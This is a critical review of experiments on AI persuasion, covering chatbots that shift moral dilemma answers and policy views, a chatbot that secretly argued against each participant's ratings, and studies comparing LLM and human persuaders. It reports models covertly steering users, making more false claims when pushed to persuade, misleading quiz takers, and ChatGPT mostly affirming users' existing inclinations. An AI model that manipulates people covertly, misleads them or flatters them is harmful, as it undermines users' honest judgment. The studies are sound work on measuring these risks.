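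Lyu and colleagues' utilitarian model worked nearly as well as their deontological one, which is somewhat surprising. In a dissertation from the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice with explanations on nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone. Deontological advice reliably led to more deontological choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. The results may differ because Lyu and colleagues' participants could reply to the models and get answers to their objections, or because they went through 20 dilemmas with an adviser that always reasoned the same way. Nobody has run an experiment to decide between these explanations.

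In the first experiment, people who talked to the deontological model had a considerable increase in D, while their U hardly changed. According to the formulas, they must have rejected more of the harmful acts in both versions of the dilemmas. They may have taken rules against harm more seriously, but they may also just have become more likely to answer no.

### From dilemmas to public policy

After the dilemmas, everyone in the second experiment gave their views on the 11 policy proposals, using scales from 1 to 7. The proposals included abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination, a ban on personal gun ownership, the death penalty and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists.

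Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological model reduced support for these policies by strengthening people's deontological inclination. They had predicted this, reasoning that a stronger deontological inclination would make people wary of taking part in a change that might violate a moral value, and so more likely to favour leaving things as they are. They had also predicted the utilitarian model's lack of effect, because people who care about consequences can disagree about what a gun ban's consequences would be. If the result holds up, a chatbot could influence someone's vote without mentioning politics, a danger that Lyu and colleagues call covert moral engineering.

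The evidence for this comes from mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It works like this:

1. Estimate how much the model changed the intermediate variable. The deontological model's group scored 0.63 higher on deontological inclination than the control group.
2. Estimate how agreement with the policy varies with that inclination among people who had the same treatment and the same utilitarian score.
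3. Multiply the two numbers. The product is the indirect effect.

For the proposal on abortion rights, the indirect effect on agreement was −0.52 points on the seven-point scale. The second number must therefore have been about −0.83, meaning that people whose deontological score was one unit higher agreed with the proposal 0.83 points less. The indirect effects on agreement were statistically significant for all of the 11 policies except the death penalty. The effects on voting were significant for all 11, though some only just. For compulsory military service, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on voting ran from −0.47 to −0.001.

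The number in step 1 is a fair estimate of the deontological model's effect, because people were randomly assigned to talk to it. The number in step 2 is only a correlation, since people's deontological inclination was not randomly assigned. Devout people, for instance, might score higher on deontological inclination and also oppose abortion because of their religion.

Suppose this is the whole reason for the correlation, and that the model raised everyone's deontological score by 0.63 without changing anyone's opinion about abortion. Within each group, people with higher scores would still agree less with abortion rights, so multiplying the two numbers would again give −0.52. Because the groups' average opinions would be identical, the analysis would also show an opposite effect of +0.52 by some other route. An indirect effect can therefore appear even when the two groups' policy views do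 not differ.

A simpler test is to compare the average policy ratings of people who talked to the deontological model with those of the control group. Lyu and colleagues instead base their conclusion about policy on the indirect effects, so it is much less secure than their conclusion about dilemmas.

It is also odd that a stronger deontological inclination should mean less support for all these policies. A Kantian has an obvious reason to oppose torture, but not to oppose restrictions on guns. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people feel more responsible for harm they cause by acting than for harm they allow, and a new law requires action. The result could also be an artifact of how the inclination was measured. In the dilemmas that process dissociation uses, someone has to act to cause the harm, so rejecting the harm always means doing nothing. *To kill or not to kill*, a review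 of ways to measure moral decision-making, describes this as a confusion between moral objections and a general preference for inaction.

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues designed another method to separate them, the CNI model, which measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that the method adds dilemmas in which a moral rule requires people to act, so that following the rule and doing nothing lead to different answers. Lyu and colleagues could have used these dilemmas to find out whether the deontological model strengthened respect for rules or only reluctance to act.

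All 11 policies were new, so a person who had become used to answering no would also have rejected them all. Wording half the proposals as plans to keep an existing law would have helped rule out this explanation.

Some of the dilemmas may also have been about the same subjects as the policies. Dilemmas that other researchers use with process dissociation include one about torturing a person to stop a bomb, and *Social class and moral judgment* gives one about an abortion to save the mother's life. If Lyu and colleagues' participants discussed these, some of them heard a model argue against abortion just before they rated a proposal on abortion rights, which would be fairly direct persuasion on the issue.

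None of this affects the finding that talking to the models changed people's answers to dilemmas. Why it did so is still unknown, because Lyu and colleagues did not measure how neutral people thought the models were or compare a consistent model with an inconsistent one.

### Five minutes with a secret persuader

The models in those experiments argued for a fixed theory regardless of what people thought at the start. Teng and colleagues instead had their chatbot argue against each person's first answer, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

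The participants were young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong, and each completed eight rounds in a laboratory. In each round they read about an act, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler or a judge taking a case in which the defendant is a friend. They had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and then rated how much punishment it deserved. After talking with a chatbot for five minutes, they gave both ratings again. The chatbot discussed the act in four of the rounds and a neutral topic in the other four.

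Participants spoke to the chatbot in Chinese, and it answered in writing. The researchers chose an experimenter who didn't understand Chinese, and told participants this, so that they could talk freely without worrying what the experimenter might think.

The chatbot ran on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot was told to lower it by bringing up things like the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the damage could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it was told to raise it by emphasizing foreseeable harm, the duties of the wrongdoer's role and better options the wrongdoer had ignored. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In every case, it had to rely mainly on questions and comparisons.

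The 26 people who gave at least one low rating and returned after two weeks became stricter about those acts. Their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Pushing for leniency had a smaller effect. It lowered the average of the high ratings by half a point at first, to 6.98, and that average was 6.81 two weeks later. In the neutral rounds, the average rating did not change significantly.

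Teng and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed people's core moral values and that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. Their results don't support the claim that it grew, because ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. Whether the effect lasted at all depends on how much of the change at follow-up was due to regression to the mean.

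### Regression to the mean in the Hong Kong experiment

The chatbot argued against each participant's first rating, so a rating that drifted back towards the middle on its own could look like persuasion. For example, a participant who usually gives favouritism about a 6 might hastily put down 8, then return to 6 the next time without having been persuaded.

The neutral rounds do not solve the problem in the main analysis, because they mix high and low first ratings. The average can stay the same as high ratings drift down and low ones drift up, so an unchanged average is not evidence that individual ratings were stable.

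The persuasion index, one of the main measures, makes this problem worse because it could come out higher in the persuasion rounds even if the chatbot persuaded no one. Teng and colleagues calculated it by dividing the change in a rating by the first rating. In the persuasion rounds, they counted any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive. In the neutral rounds, they counted increases as positive and decreases as negative. A drift from 8 to 7 therefore adds 0.125 to the index if the chatbot argued for leniency, and subtracts 0.125 if it talked about cats and dogs.

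In their supplement, Teng and colleagues address the concern about regression by separating neutral rounds with first ratings above 5 from those with first ratings below 5, which is the right comparison. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved in the direction the chatbot argued for in the persuasion rounds but had not changed significantly in the matching neutral rounds. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and marginal for leniency (p = 0.045).

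So the chatbot probably did change ratings at the time. Another doubt remains, because only the persuasion rounds gave people a reason to think about the act again. Most people can remember and repeat their rating after five minutes discussing pets, but they are more likely to form a fresh judgment after five minutes discussing the act itself. The drift could therefore appear even if the chatbot had not argued for any position. Like Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, this one did not include an impartial discussion of the same case for comparison.

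The reply about the two-week follow-up is much weaker. Teng and colleagues compared ratings given right after the conversations with ratings given two weeks later. High ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly (p = 0.005), while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this to mean that the persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean.

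It could equally mean that the ratings in the neutral rounds later changed by as much. Suppose the chatbot lowers an average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, where it stays, while similar ratings in the neutral rounds remain at 7.5 for five minutes and then drift down to 7.0 over two weeks. This would produce exactly the pattern that Teng and colleagues found, but by the end the chatbot would have made no difference. The researchers needed to compare the change from the first rating to the last in the persuasion rounds with the change in neutral rounds that had similar first ratings. They don't report that comparison, so their claim of a lasting change in moral values remains unproven.

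The evidence for low ratings is less clear. Low ratings also drifted upwards in the neutral rounds, the difference between the two kinds of round was not significant (p = 0.12), and few people gave low ratings. The push towards strictness was the larger effect at the time, so it may be more likely to hold up in a fair test.

The punishment ratings also give some reason for caution. The persuasion index for punishment was higher in the persuasion rounds at first, but not two weeks later. Arguments for leniency did not significantly reduce the punishment that people wanted at either point. Arguments for strictness increased it significantly only at the follow-up, which is odd timing for an effect. Teng and colleagues suggest that punishment is a separate kind of judgment and that their instructions to the chatbot concerned only immorality. Both explanations are plausible, but the immorality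 rating also determined the direction of the chatbot's arguments, so regression to the mean should affect that rating most. If regression accounted for a good part of the change in immorality ratings, we would expect punishment ratings to change much less, as they did.

Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This inference is weak, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. They also suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people, because conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days in an earlier experiment. But their own experiment included no human persuader, and its lasting effect is the most doubtful of its results.

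### Older people and counterarguments

Tamura and colleagues also had a language model argue against people's first answers. They had no control group, so they could not show how persuasive the model was, but they compared different people who read the same arguments.

The participants were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. After each participant judged a dilemma, the experimenter reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it. The researchers had recorded the videos in advance so that everyone who gave the same answer saw the same text. The text contained logical objections from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. Participants read it aloud and then judged the dilemma again.

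On the switch dilemma, 39% of the older people changed sides, compared with 23% of the younger ones. On the footbridge dilemma, 41% of the older people and 32% of the younger ones did. Overall, this age difference was not statistically significant, but older people's ratings moved significantly further on the switch dilemma.

Tamura and colleagues suggest cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to save mental effort, as an explanation. Older people who changed sides on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten intelligence subtests than those who did not. There was no such difference on the switch dilemma, which fits the explanation poorly because age mattered more on that dilemma. Inexperience with language models is another possible cause. Only 12% of the older people had ever used one, compared with 84% of the younger people, and a machine that writes fluent arguments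 may seem more authoritative to someone who has never seen one.

The experimenter may have added some pressure. Reminding people of their answer, having them read out five objections to it and then asking again could easily suggest that the answer was wrong. The researchers told everyone afterwards that the dilemmas had no correct answers and that the AI had not found their judgment mistaken, but participants needed to hear this before they judged the dilemmas again.

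General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides, and neither did experience with language models. On both dilemmas, people who had found the choice difficult were more likely to change sides. On the switch dilemma, so were people with little confidence in their first answer. The result for trust is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must trust machines before machines can persuade them, though trusting AI in general is different from trusting a particular argument. Participants may have accepted any argument that seemed good enough, as Landes and colleagues propose. The link with confidence could also be partly an effect of the scale, because unsure people probably choose answers near the middle, where a single step counts as changing sides.

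Tamura and colleagues had expected arguments to work better on the switch dilemma than on the footbridge dilemma, where the thought of pushing a man to his death arouses stronger feelings. Haidt's theory suggests the same. Slightly more people changed sides on the footbridge dilemma, but the difference was not significant. The study had no control group to show whether random changes of mind were more common on one dilemma than on the other, so this result can't refute Haidt's theory. But it doesn't support the view that a purely logical argument from a machine must fail when feelings are strong.

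Tamura and colleagues argue that a reversal rate above 30% is substantial by citing research in which people moved only 20% to 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. The comparison doesn't work, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is how far people moved. They acknowledge that they never tested the same counterarguments from a human, and that any coherent argument might have changed as many minds.

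## Comparisons with human persuaders

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether the models were more persuasive than people. Other researchers have compared the two many times, though mostly on political, medical and factual questions. Models and people were about equally persuasive in the early comparisons, but models were clearly more persuasive in the largest recent one. How much of that advantage would carry over to moral questions depends on what causes it.

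### From ties to a lead

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Huang and Wang (2023) found in a meta-analysis that AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reached the same conclusion about language models. It covered seven studies that compared language models with people directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

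The average difference can be near zero even if language models are more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others. The researchers estimate that about three quarters of the variation in the results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, now very old models. The researchers tried to explain the variation with a statistical model that included the format, the subject and the language model. In its estimates, language models did better in conversations than with single messages, but GPT-3 was also more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being equal. The GPT-3 result is probably a sign of overfitting, a risk the researchers mention, because the statistical model had five predictors and only twelve results.

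The human-written messages were often weak too. Hackenburg and Ibrahim note that research that found models and humans equally persuasive on political issues took its human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing websites, whose writing can be poor. Matching people who were paid a small fee to write a paragraph is a modest achievement.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant live for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side to argue. In some debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

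When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent (95% confidence interval: 26% to 161%). Equally persuasive debaters would each come out ahead half the time, leaving ties aside, which is odds of 1 to 1. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 came out ahead about 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 did about as well as people, and the information did not detectably help human debaters.

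On the topics that people felt most strongly about, GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant, though the sample may have been too small to detect a real one. Most debates also pushed people further towards the side they had to argue. Personalised GPT-4 was the only kind of opponent that avoided this, so part of its lead came from not pushing people further away from its own side.

A much larger experiment casts doubt on the importance of personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults and tested three ways of tailoring the arguments to the listener. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. In the debates, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information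 was only just significant (p = 0.04), so 81% may well be an overestimate. Models may not need personal information to outperform people. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that they did better than people at writing donation appeals across levels of personalisation.

Human persuaders with nothing to gain may not try very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions, and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer they were assigned to argue for. The assigned answer was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when the persuader was a person.

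People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, so much of that agreement would have occurred without persuasion. Changes in accuracy are a better measure. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when arguing for correct answers and lowered it by 15 when arguing for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 8 points in each direction. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, but it too was better than they were at misleading quiz takers.

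Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each question after that. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with Claude 61% of the time afterward, compared with 73% otherwise. Human persuaders who failed in the same way lost no influence. This drop in Claude's influence may protect listeners less in moral arguments, where they can seldom check whether the model is wrong.

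### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human persuaders. The revised version of their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The first three used ten British policy proposals and text conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

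The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved people by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The human persuaders all did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
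| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The lead over coached debaters comes from one experiment, while the other leads come from a pooled analysis of three experiments. The equivalent lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

The tournament had 1,154 entrants, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

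The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, allowing for luck, and found that none in the first two experiments beat the AI average. AI was also more persuasive on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

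The format favoured the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people on doorsteps, and in a text chat they couldn't use their voice or manner. The software also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written messages out of the human conversations, but they probably slowed people down. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a priest. They are strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than people in text conversations with strangers about policy, but they don't establish that it is more persuasive in general.

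### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

The researchers gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI, as chess players have learned from programs that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI and read the instructions it had worked from. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

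The coached debaters then wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.5 to 2.5), and they were still 4.1 points behind.

Slowing the model down worked much better. Before coaching, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers made some of the models wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day with this formula:

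target for remaining messages = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

The debaters' average for this purpose was 51 words. If a model had averaged 60 words after half the data had been collected, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers assigned participants at random, this is good evidence that speed and length together gave the AI its lead over the best human group, but it doesn't show which of the two mattered, or why. The slower conversations may have been less persuasive because they were duller or because they were less informative. Participants enjoyed them less, but their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong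 the arguments were fell by nearly twice as much.

### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let a persuader make more claims. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, which includes statements like "This policy will save the health service £2 billion" but not "this policy is unfair". The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

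The researchers then compared average claim density with how far people's views moved across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups (R² = 0.89). The analysis used a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counted as much as going from 20 to 40. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in individual conversations, the gap in persuasiveness between AI and humans almost disappeared.

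The fit is striking, but the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. World-class debaters make more claims than ordinary volunteers, but they also know more, organise their arguments better and choose their points more carefully. Restricting the AI changed its speed, message length and claim density together. Any of these differences could produce a high R² even if the number of claims had no effect on persuasion. The researchers did find that the number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of words, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, but this is also only a correlation.

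Their own figures also suggest that the number of claims is not all that matters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. The debaters may have picked better claims, or made up the difference with moral and personal appeals that a fact-checker would not count.

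Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues came closer to an experiment on claim density by randomly varying the models' instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the fact-based instruction and fewer than 10 with other instructions. However, the instruction changed the kind of argument as well as the number of claims. A cleaner test would have the same model make ten claims in some conversations and thirty in others, with the same number of words and the same delays.

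Claim density can't explain every case in which a model persuades better than people do. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. Its success when it had personal information about the people it debated therefore can't have come from writing more.

Liu and colleagues suggest confidence as another explanation. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, and quiz takers agreed more with persuaders who used them. But in the policy experiments, the AI persuaders used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce the AI persuaders' advantage. Confident wording may help in a quiz, where a listener wants to know who has the right answer, but it doesn't explain the AI advantage in general.

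### False claims and fading effects

Factual claims don't have to be true to persuade. In the policy experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with people's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

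Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that methods which made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, because a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than when it was told to use facts. Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

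The effects on attitudes also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments gave new ratings 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead was still statistically significant but had shrunk to 1.5 points.

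The earlier research with GPT-4o found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so the two results are consistent with a steady decline. People were probably not just being polite to the researchers, since politeness would not last for months. But a single conversation seems much less powerful than the immediate scores suggest. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but neither experiment tested this.

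### Asking for money

Giving to charity is closer to moral persuasion than most of these policy questions, and researchers can observe it directly. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The 18 canvassers worked for a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

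Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%, a difference of 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person. The difference arose mainly because Claude's donors gave larger amounts, though more people also donated after talking to Claude. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave then, and the difference between them was 1.4 points (confidence interval: −2.2 to 5.0).

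Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect on donations even immediately after the conversation. Their participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. On average, those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 chose to give £25.80, those who discussed it with another participant £28.30, and those who discussed it with nobody £30.40. None of the differences was significant.

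The smaller sample of 572 does not explain the conflict. An effect as large as Claude's would have added about £20, and the researchers would almost certainly have detected it with groups of this size. A bad impression of ChatGPT does not explain it either, since people rated it as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words and shared facts about the charity more often. Long, informative messages can be persuasive in a policy debate, but they were not enough here.

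Claude was instructed to persuade people to donate. ChatGPT was given an explanation of the lottery, told that a user would ask for advice and instructed to stay on topic, but it was not asked to favour the charity. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87% of the chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and a model that mostly agrees with people will not change what they do, even if they think highly of it.

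This explanation also fits the human results. The canvassers had set out to raise money and raised some, while Maier and colleagues' human advisers had no such aim and had no detectable effect. Still, the experiments differed in other ways:

- Maier and colleagues told people whether their adviser was an AI or a person, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not.
- Giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away part of a £97 prize, even an uncertain one.
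- The charities were different, and professional fundraisers are not comparable with other survey participants.

A third experiment shows how much such details can matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade people to support campaigning organisations. In the first of two studies, this raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus, less than a quarter of the effect for Save the Children. So telling a model to persuade may be necessary for a large effect, but it is not sufficient. To isolate the effect of the instruction, researchers would have to keep the charity, the sum and the source label the same and randomly vary only whether the model was told to raise donations.

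The same paper gives a reason to doubt that claim density explains the donations. The models also asked people to sign real petitions, and across both studies the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second study, telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with about 20 for the other methods. The effects on behaviour came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the persuader may have got them to act without changing their view of what is right.

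### Cadets and their advisers

Few experiments compare human and AI advisers on a moral decision. Maier and colleagues mention two, with different results. Leib and colleagues (2024) found that advice in favour of dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI. Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that human advice made people act more generously in economic games than AI advice did.

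Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advisers people had got to know. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a human. Afterwards, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save every civilian but kill 6 million people, while sacrificing all the civilians would kill 4 million.

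The assistant first recommended keeping the total number of deaths as low as possible. After this advice, 49% of the cadets with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again. About a third of all the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start.

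The figures are nearly identical, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, and the advice to protect civilians always came last. Most importantly, both kinds of assistant recommended the same thing, so the experiment tested whether it matters who gives the advice, not which assistant argues better. Landes and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with a fictitious philosopher, which also found similar results for the two, had the same limitation.

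Doubts about the source did not always decide the outcome. One cadet wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others made similar remarks, yet the robot's advice swayed as large a share of cadets as the human's did. The cadets also changed back quickly, so a shift after one piece of advice may reveal little about a person's settled views.

### When the facts are agreed

If the models' edge comes from making more factual claims, it should be largest where people disagree because they believe different things about the world. Many moral disputes are partly like this. Whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive depends a good deal on whether lobsters feel pain. But people can also agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about what is right. Compare two questions about shoplifting:

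1. Should courts give shoplifters community work instead of short prison sentences?
2. A judge knows for certain that a shoplifter will never steal again, and that nobody else will ever learn what sentence he receives. Does he still deserve to be punished?

On the first question, a persuader can use many facts, such as reoffending rates, the cost of a prison place and the results of reforms abroad. A voter who favours prison because she thinks it prevents theft may change her mind when she hears that it doesn't, without changing her values. A model that can make 37 claims in 15 minutes has an obvious advantage over a person who can make five.

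The second question holds the facts about deterrence fixed, and reoffending rates are irrelevant because this man will not reoffend. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer will still disagree with someone who thinks punishment must do some good, and more statistics won't settle the matter.

Whether the models would keep their advantage on the second question depends on why claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons and say that their data can't distinguish between them. If each claim persuades by adding a little evidence, the advantage should mostly disappear, because there is hardly any evidence to add here. If making many claims raises the chance of finding one that suits the listener, the advantage could survive, because a model can produce analogies and counterexamples as quickly as statistics. For example, it could produce an argument about whether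 the man's victim is owed something, or about whether we would punish someone who had lost all memory of the theft. And if people take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case, a long list of moral points might impress them just as much.

Some evidence suggests that models can influence people without giving them new facts. Lyu and colleagues' models changed people's verdicts on dilemmas in which the outcomes were already given, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot relied mainly on questions and comparisons. But neither result shows whether a model is better than a person at this kind of argument.

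The best indirect evidence suggests that models' success with facts doesn't automatically extend to arguments from values. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared different instructions and found that telling a model to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. They measured agreement with a policy, though, so moral arguments could still work on moral questions.

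AI's edge over human persuaders may also depend on the listener. Figures on deterrence should matter more to people with a strong utilitarian inclination than to people with a protected value at stake, whether a debater or a model supplies them. But AI's lead in the policy experiments was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, so opposition alone doesn't make people resistant to AI persuasion. The researchers could test the role of factual claims by giving their debaters and models both shoplifting questions. If the models led on the first but not the second, their edge would probably come from factual claims.

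## Perceived neutrality and hidden motives

Perceived neutrality concerns what the listener believes about the persuader, unlike speed, length and claim density, which are features of what the persuader writes. Lyu and colleagues expect it to help language models with moral persuasion. People discount a message when they suspect an ulterior motive, and they think a model has no motives, so the same message should move them more when it comes from a model than from a person.

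If this is right, a model could be more persuasive than a person without arguing any better. Its advantage should also depend on who the human persuader is, because it comes only from listeners' suspicion of that persuader. Someone buying a used car might well trust a chatbot over the salesman, but not over a sister who knows about cars.

### How people deal with persuaders

Most research on ulterior motives comes from marketing. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, the listener is as active as the persuader. A car salesman, for example, picks tactics that might sell the car. The buyer wants a reliable car at a fair price, and copes with those tactics using what she knows about cars, the salesman and persuasion in general.

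What a car buyer knows about sales tactics can change how she interprets a salesman's remark. Suppose he mentions that another customer is coming to see the car at four. She may hurry if she takes this as information, but if she recognises it as a tactic, she learns something about the salesman and may slow down or leave. Similarly, asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, but the effect shrinks once they learn that such questions can influence them.

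The evidence from advertising mostly supports the model. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on sponsored content, advertising that resembles ordinary articles or posts. Telling people about the sponsorship made them resist the content more and lowered their opinion of the source and the brand. Another meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), notes that most studies point this way but their results vary considerably.

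A motive harms a persuader only if the listener thinks of it, so some of the variation comes from the listener. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The loss-avoiding group judged a brand more harshly only when the signs of manipulation were subtle. The two groups judged it alike when the signs were obvious or absent, and when something else had already made people suspicious.

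All this concerns products, where everyone knows the motive is money. Someone who argues that eating meat is wrong usually has nothing to sell, though listeners may suspect her of wanting to feel superior. It is less clear how much people discount moral arguments because they suspect such motives.

### Having no motives and being neutral

A leaflet has no motives of its own, but people wouldn't call one from a tobacco company neutral, because it serves the company's motives. In Friestad and Wright's model, the persuader is whoever the listener holds responsible for the attempt, which could be a firm rather than the person or thing that delivers the message. The persuader behind a chatbot might therefore be its developer or whoever wrote its instructions.

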